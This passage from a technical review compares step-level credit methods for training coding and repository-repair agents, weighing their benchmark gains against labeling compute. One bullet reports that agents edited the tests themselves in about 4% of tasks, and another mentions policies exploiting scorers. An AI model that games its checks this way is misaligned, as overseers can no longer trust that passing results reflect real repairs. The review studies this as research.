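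Some training failures can also be fixed without step labels. The repository agents in *SWE-Master* (2026) sometimes ran out of time and got no reward despite useful partial work, which led training to collapse. The developers made these agents submit what they had and gave them a reduced reward if the patch passed.

### The reported gains side by side

The table compares step methods with outcome-based training. Scores are percentages. The benchmarks and starting models differ, so gains are not directly comparable across rows.

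| Method | Policy size (parameters) | Benchmark | Baseline → step credit | Main extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, Qwen | 7 billion | LiveCodeBench | 27.5 → 30.1 | 20 completions per tested prefix, then training a scorer |
| Dai and colleagues, Doubao-Lite | About 7 billion | LiveCodeBench | 28.2 → 29.8 | Same |
| Ye and colleagues, block labels | 6.7 billion | APPS+ | 36.1 → 38.8 | A teacher rewrites parts of correct programs |
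| Kumar and colleagues | 6.7 billion | HumanEval | 79.0 → 82.1 | 18% more training time |
| Xie and colleagues, step rubrics | 8 billion | LiveCodeBench | 40.1 → 41.9 | GPT-5 writes rubrics and a judge reads each solution |
| Han and colleagues, Qwen | 4 billion | Average of three | 24.2 → 26.0 | A frontier model solves each problem and reads the solutions |
| Han and colleagues, Phi | 3.8 billion | Average of three | 21.7 → 24.9 | Same |
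| Gan and colleagues | 7 billion | Writing tests that expose bugs | 25.2 → 27.7 | Eight completions per step, a judge and a scorer |
| Shan and colleagues | 8 billion | LiveCodeBench | 39.6 → 43.2 | 13% more time per training step |

The gains range from 1.6 to 3.6 points. In the programming experiments by Han and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues, they shrink to about a point when the control has the same teacher or rubrics. Much of the benefit in those two studies therefore seems to come from the extra information rather than from where it is applied in the solution.

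None of these comparisons fully matches total computation, including the computation used to produce the step credit. Shan and colleagues' comparison comes closest because their method needs no separate labels. Han and colleagues' comparison with a whole-solution control is also close because the control uses the same teacher, but their comparison with ordinary GRPO is not.

ByteDance's labels probably took more compute than its policy training. For Qwen, ByteDance trained the scorer on 165,000 failed programs with a usable opening. Finding the first bad line in each program requires at least one prefix from which all 20 completions fail, so the labels needed at least 3.3 million completions. The PPO run took about 300 steps with 4,096 responses each, or about 1.2 million responses, some to non-programming prompts. Completions are shorter than full responses, but the labeling estimate leaves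 out the other prefixes in each search and the programs the researchers later discarded.

Dai and colleagues observed that the baseline had stopped improving after about 300 steps, so running it longer might not have helped. The extra computation could instead have gone into more solutions per problem or new problems.

Repeated runs are also scarce. Dai and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and Shan and colleagues each report one score per method, with no spread across training runs. Some average several sampled answers per test problem, which makes the score of one trained model more precise but does not show how much the score would change in a second training run. *RLVP* reports two runs, but on tasks that neither agent solved.

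### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

A decisive experiment would use the same starting model, problems, tests and training algorithm throughout. It would also fix the total computing budget, counting the labels, the judge and any earlier run that supplies data or a critic. The researchers would compare four versions:

1. Final results alone, with the rest of the budget spent on more solutions.
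2. Final results and step scores, with the step scores averaged over each solution.
3. The same scores applied to their own steps.
4. The same scores shuffled among the steps of each solution.

If the third version outperforms the second, that would show that the position of the credit matters. The fourth would show whether any uneven credit helps, which is plausible because Guo and colleagues got most of their gain in mathematics by restricting updates to low-probability tokens. If the third also outperforms the first, that would show that step credit is worth the extra resources it requires.

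Each version would need several independent training runs. If scores typically vary by one point between runs, having an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain would take about four runs per version, and a one-point gain would take about 16. The researchers would choose all settings using separate problems before looking at the final benchmark.

The experiment should include policies well above 8 billion parameters and solutions with thousands of tokens of reasoning. The final benchmark should use new problems with strong tests, including hard problems that the starting model sometimes solves. People should also check the reasoning behind a sample of passing programs without knowing which policy produced each one, because two policies with the same pass rate may differ in how often their reasoning relies on a false claim.

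## Whether step-level credit is affordable on long programming tasks

Most policies in the training experiments wrote one program per attempt. A coding agent instead works in a repository, the files that make up a software project, and each step is an action such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. In the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang estimates that a repair task takes 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, compared with one turn and 1,000 to 5,000 tokens for a MATH problem. Step credit could therefore help more on a repair task, but measuring it also takes more compute.

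Sampling a rollout from the middle of a written solution requires only the text so far, but an agent's rollout also requires the repository as it stood at that moment, including every edited file and installed package. Zhang notes that resetting such an environment can take seconds to minutes. The completer must then perform all the remaining actions and run the tests, which may take minutes more on a large project.

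The restored copy must also behave like the original. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, ran the reference fix for each training task three times and dropped the task if any test result changed between runs. This removed 6.8% of the tasks in one collection and 9.4% in another. They also froze the versions of all software packages and replayed recorded network responses.

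### The cost of labeling every action

Suppose an attempt has 60 actions. The developer samples eight rollouts from the problem alone and eight after each of the first 59 actions. Each rollout takes five minutes to restore the repository, finish the task and run the tests. Running the tests alone takes two minutes.

| Method | Rollouts | Machine time |
|---|---|---|
| Test the finished attempt once | 0 | 2 minutes |
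| Eight rollouts at every point | 480 | 40 hours |
| Binary search for the first bad action | At most 56 | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| Eight rollouts before and after each of four selected actions | 64 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| One alternative at each of four selected actions | 4 | 20 minutes |

Labeling every action takes 1,200 times as long as the single test run. For a GRPO group of eight attempts, labeling takes 320 machine-hours per problem. More machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total machine time.

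A developer who relies on final results could use the same computation for new attempts. Rollouts from evenly spaced points are on average about half as long as a full attempt, so 480 of them take about as much computation as 244 new attempts. The computation for rollouts grows with the square of the task's length, because a longer attempt has more points to label and each rollout has more actions left. At 120 actions, the rollouts would take roughly four times as much computation.

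Published timings suggest that five minutes per rollout is realistic. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured 5.6 seconds to generate an action, about one second to execute it and 8.9 seconds for the final tests. At that speed the 480 rollouts would take 28 hours, not counting the time to restore the repository. The agents in *TreeFlex* (2026) were slower, taking 98 and 132 turns and 22 to 25 minutes per task. At their speeds the rollouts would take 40 to 62 hours.

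Binary search takes much less compute, but it finds only one bad action and may not work well in a repository. It relies on rollouts usually failing after a serious mistake, but an agent can often undo a bad edit with one command. A capable completer might therefore succeed from almost any point, and the search would then locate the error later than it occurred.

### Trying one alternative at a few actions

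Li and colleagues tested the cheapest kind of rollout in the table. Their method selects up to four actions in an attempt, restores the repository to the moment before each one, and has the policy take a different action and continue to the end. The credit for the original action is

$$\hat A_t = R(\tau) - R(\tilde\tau_t),$$

where R(τ) is the test result of the original attempt and R(τ̃_t) is the result of the alternative. Both are 0 or 1. All other actions keep their ordinary outcome-based advantage.

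The method prioritizes actions that the policy was uncertain about and that may change the repository. It multiplies the policy's uncertainty by 1.6 for a file edit, 1.45 for a shell command, 1.15 for a focused test and 1 for reading a file. It then selects the actions with the highest scores, excluding any whose uncertainty is below a minimum.

Credit from a single alternative is noisy. If the original action and the alternative each lead to success 40% of the time, the credit should be 0, but it will be +1 or -1 in 48% of cases. The method also compares an action only with *different* actions, so the credit isn't quite the ordinary advantage. Suppose the policy makes one edit 90% of the time, which leads to success 50% of the time, and otherwise makes an edit that leads to success 30% of the time. The ordinary advantage of the common edit is 0.02, while this method gives it an average credit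 of 0.20.

Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,472 repair tasks and tested it on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They also ran ordinary GRPO for as long as their method on the same eight processors, which allowed 37,824 attempts instead of 24,000. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three training runs.

| Training time | GRPO | Credit from alternatives |
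|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 34.6 | 37.2 |
| 20 hours | 36.1 | 40.1 |
| 30 hours | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| 40 hours | 36.7 | 41.7 |

This is unusually good evidence that step credit can be worth the extra compute, because the comparison counts the extra rollouts and includes repeated runs. GRPO had almost stopped improving, so more attempts would probably not have closed the gap.

A smaller experiment tested whether the benefit came from the credit or just from the extra attempts. With 48 processor-hours per run, GRPO solved 33.3% of tasks. Using the alternatives only to replace failed attempts with successful ones gave 34.4%, and using them to assign credit gave 36.2%.

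The method's advantage over GRPO depends on keeping the overhead of restoring and replaying low. In single runs with the same small budget, the method solved 36.2% of tasks at the measured overhead, 34.8% at twice that overhead and 33.2% at four times, compared with 33.4% for GRPO. A project with slow tests or a large environment could easily have enough overhead to erase the advantage.

The experiment also provides little evidence about written reasoning. The model ran with thinking mode off and generated only about 3,200 tokens per attempt, so the credit went mainly to its tool calls.

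### Comparing attempts that pass through the same state

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026, 56 of which propose a method of assigning credit. Many methods for agents do not run new rollouts at every action. Instead, they compare attempts the policy has already made, review an attempt once its result is known, or train a model to score actions.

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which takes the first of these routes. It looks for states that occur in several attempts at the same task and compares what the agent did next. As *State2State* (2026) points out, this needs no extra rollouts. *ARLArena* (2026) writes the combined advantage as

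$$A'_{i,k} = A_i + \omega\,\frac{R_{i,k} - \mathrm{mean}(G)}{F(G)}.$$

A_i is the usual advantage of attempt i, and R_{i,k} is the reward that followed its action k, with later rewards discounted. G is the set of these rewards for all actions taken from the same state. F is a scaling factor, and ω sets the weight of the comparison.

Suppose four attempts reach a point where the agent has opened a failing test but changed nothing. Two then read the function under test, and both eventually pass. The other two edit the function immediately, and one passes. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the mean result is 0.75, so before scaling and discounting each reading action gets +0.25. The edits get +0.25 and -0.75, an average of -0.25.

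GiGPO works well where states recur. In WebShop, a simulated online store, many attempts reach the same product page. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO raised success on WebShop from 66.1% under GRPO to 72.8%, and on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, from 77.6% to 90.8%.

It helped much less in repositories. Cui and colleagues trained the same base model with several methods and tested each version on SWE-bench Verified and on 731 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer repairs. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over four attempts per task.

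| Training method | Source of step credit | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 58.2 | 33.9 |
| GiGPO | Attempts in the same state | 58.4 | 34.7 |
| GraphGPO | Distance to success in a graph of past attempts | 59.9 | 35.1 |
| SWE-TRACE | Task-specific rubrics | 60.5 | 36.6 |
| SWE-MILE | Tests and files seen during the attempt | 63.8 | 39.3 |

Cui and colleagues suggest that the states of a repository are too varied to match often. If two agents' edits to a file differ by even one character, the agents are no longer in the same state. Looser matching helps only partly. *KnowGPO* (2026) tested search agents and treated states as equal if the retrieved text was very similar, but almost half of the steps still had nothing to compare with. When groups are small, chance events later in an attempt can also distort the comparison. *AdaStep* (2026) therefore gives less weight to states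 where the choice of action explains little of the variation in results.

### Judging actions in hindsight

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose a method called HCAPO that needs no matching states. After an attempt, it adds the successful result to the model's prompt and calculates how probable each of the agent's actions now looks. If h_t is this probability for action t, averaged over its tokens, the credit (leaving out discounting) is

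$$Q_t = \rho_t R, \qquad \rho_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{h_t}{\bar h},\, C_{\min},\, C_{\max}\right),$$

where R is the final result, h̄ is the average of h_t over the attempt, and the clip keeps the ratio between two limits. The method then compares Q_t with the group's values at the same time step and adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

In a successful attempt whose four actions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.8. Dividing each probability by the average gives a ratio of 1.13 for the first two actions, 0.75 for the third and 1 for the last. Calculating these ratios took 8.3% of training time, because the model only has to score text that already exists.

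A 7-billion-parameter model trained with HCAPO solved 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks, 13.8 and 7.7 percentage points more than with GRPO. HCAPO's lead over GiGPO was at most one point. Tan and colleagues did not test HCAPO on software, and their WebShop attempts averaged only six to eight steps.

Judging by the formula, the method would have two difficulties with repairs. In a failed attempt R is 0, so every action has a Q_t of 0 and the harmful edit gets the same score as the sound ones before it. The ratio also compares an action with the rest of the attempt rather than with its own probability before the model was given the result. A routine command such as listing files may therefore get a high ratio because it is easy to predict. Zhang adds that knowing the result isn't enough to distinguish a helpful action from a lucky one.

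### Scorers for agent actions

A developer can pay for a scorer once and then use it on every attempt. According to Zhang, AgentPRM avoids rollouts by training a scorer on consecutive predictions:

$$V_{\mathrm{new}}(s) = (1-\alpha)\,V(s) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma V(s')\big).$$

The scorer's predictions can be updated after each action using V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s') − V(s)], where V is the predicted value, s and s' are the states before and after the action, r is any immediate reward, γ is the discount and α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the scorer gives 0.4 before the agent finds the relevant function and 0.7 afterwards. With α = 0.1 and no discount or immediate reward, training raises the earlier prediction to 0.43. AgentPRM reports eight times better sample efficiency than training a scorer on Monte Carlo labels, but early errors in the predictions can spread to other states.

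The best evidence on software comes from SWE-TRACE, which scores an agent's work against rubrics for each task. It gained 2.3 and 2.7 points over GRPO in the table above. Li and colleagues also tested it, and it solved 39.1% of SWE-bench Verified after 29 hours of training, while GRPO solved 36.5% after 30 hours. The scoring was therefore worth the compute in that test too.

Scoring can take even less compute. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes a fixed model that estimates the probability that each action made progress. The model scores a 50-action attempt in a few seconds. At that speed, the accuracy of the scores and the risk that the policy learns to exploit them matter more than the compute required.

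### Whether an action runs and whether it helps

Programming tasks also supply signals before the final test. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CodeTool*, separate two of them for models that write code to call external services. The *on-the-spot reward* is 1 if the code for a call runs and 0 if it doesn't. The *latent reward* measures whether the call helps to complete the task:

$$R_{\mathrm{latent}} = \alpha^{\,1-\mathrm{LR}}\,\beta^{\,\tau/L}.$$

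LR is the share of rollouts that succeed after the call, and τ is their average number of steps. The constants α and β are at most 1, so the reward falls when success becomes less likely or takes longer. Lu and colleagues train a process reward model to predict this reward because the correct result is often unknown when the model is in use.

*CodeTool* uses the rewards to choose among candidate calls while the model works, not to train the model that writes them. It picks the call with the highest sum of the two rewards. The latent reward can't exceed 1, so a call that runs always beats one that doesn't. Suppose α is 0.5 and the length penalty is 0.9 for both candidates. A call that runs but leads to success in one of eight rollouts scores 1.49. A call that fails to run but leads to success in six of eight, because its error message is informative, scores 0.76.

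This order can be wrong for a coding agent, because an agent trying to reproduce a reported crash needs a command that crashes. Compilation has the opposite weakness, since code can compile and still be wrong, as with the window program.

### Individual tests and files

Individual tests provide more information. In *SWE-MILE*, Cui and colleagues run the tests whenever the agent changes the repository and compute

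$$\Phi^{\mathrm{test}} = p - 0.1\cdot\mathbf 1[b>0] - 0.5\,b,$$

where p is the share of initially failing tests that now pass and b is the share of initially passing tests that now fail. The middle term subtracts 0.1 if the agent has broken any test at all. If an edit repairs one of two failing tests and breaks one of 100 others, the score rises from 0 to 0.395.

A second score measures how many of the relevant files the agent has found, where the relevant files are usually those the reference fix changes. A file counts as 0.2 if its name appears in search results and 1 once the agent has seen its contents. The method adds the two scores, weighting the test score by 0.2 and the file score by 0.05. Each action's credit is the change in this total plus a reduced share of later changes. The method then adds this credit to the advantage from the final result.

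The tests run on a copy of the repository while the agent continues working. The agents changed the repository about four times per attempt and each test run took 7.3 seconds, so the average attempt finished only two seconds later. This would not work as well with slow tests. At two minutes per run, four runs would take eight minutes, longer than the average attempt in that experiment.

*SWE-MILE* scored 5.6 points higher than GRPO on SWE-bench Verified and 5.4 points higher on Pro. It beat the fairest control, which uses the same training algorithm without the credit for tests and files, by 4.4 and 4.6 points respectively. Removing only the test credit lowered the Verified score by 3.1 points, and removing only the file credit lowered it by 1.8. The results tables don't report how much scores varied across training runs.

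These signals can mislead too:

- **Temporary failures.** A sound reorganization of the code may break 40 of 100 tests until the next edit repairs them. The first edit gets -0.06 for the broken tests and only 0.01 back for the repair, although it was necessary.
- **Weak tests.** As with Monte Carlo labels, an edit that only satisfies a weak test earns the same credit as a real repair.
- **Changed tests.** An agent can edit the tests themselves. Li and colleagues counted this as a failure and found it in about 4.3% of tasks after GRPO and 3.9% after their own method, so step credit barely reduced it.
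- **Relevant files.** An agent earns credit for opening the right file even if it misunderstands the contents. If it finds a valid repair in another file, it gets no file credit for that.

None of these signals checks what the agent writes before it acts. *SWE-MILE* gives the reasoning and the action in a step the same credit, so a false statement still gets credit when the edit that follows it is useful.

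### How long the tested tasks are

Zhang writes that researchers had evaluated credit methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns. The software experiments allowed longer attempts. Li and colleagues set a limit of 50 turns, while Cui and colleagues allowed 200 for repairs and 500 for building a whole repository from a description. Compared with GRPO, *SWE-MILE* raised the average score from 28.0 to 33.1 on one whole-repository benchmark and from 51.3 to 54.7 on another.

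However, the agents used much less than the limit. Those trained with *SWE-MILE* averaged 90 and 73 turns on the whole-repository benchmarks, and the longest average for any step-credit method here was 121 turns, for SWE-TRACE on SWE-bench Pro. The evidence therefore extends only to about 120 actions, and the one comparison at equal training time only to 50. Zhang mentions research agents whose experiments last for days, but none of these software experiments tested step credit on tasks that long.
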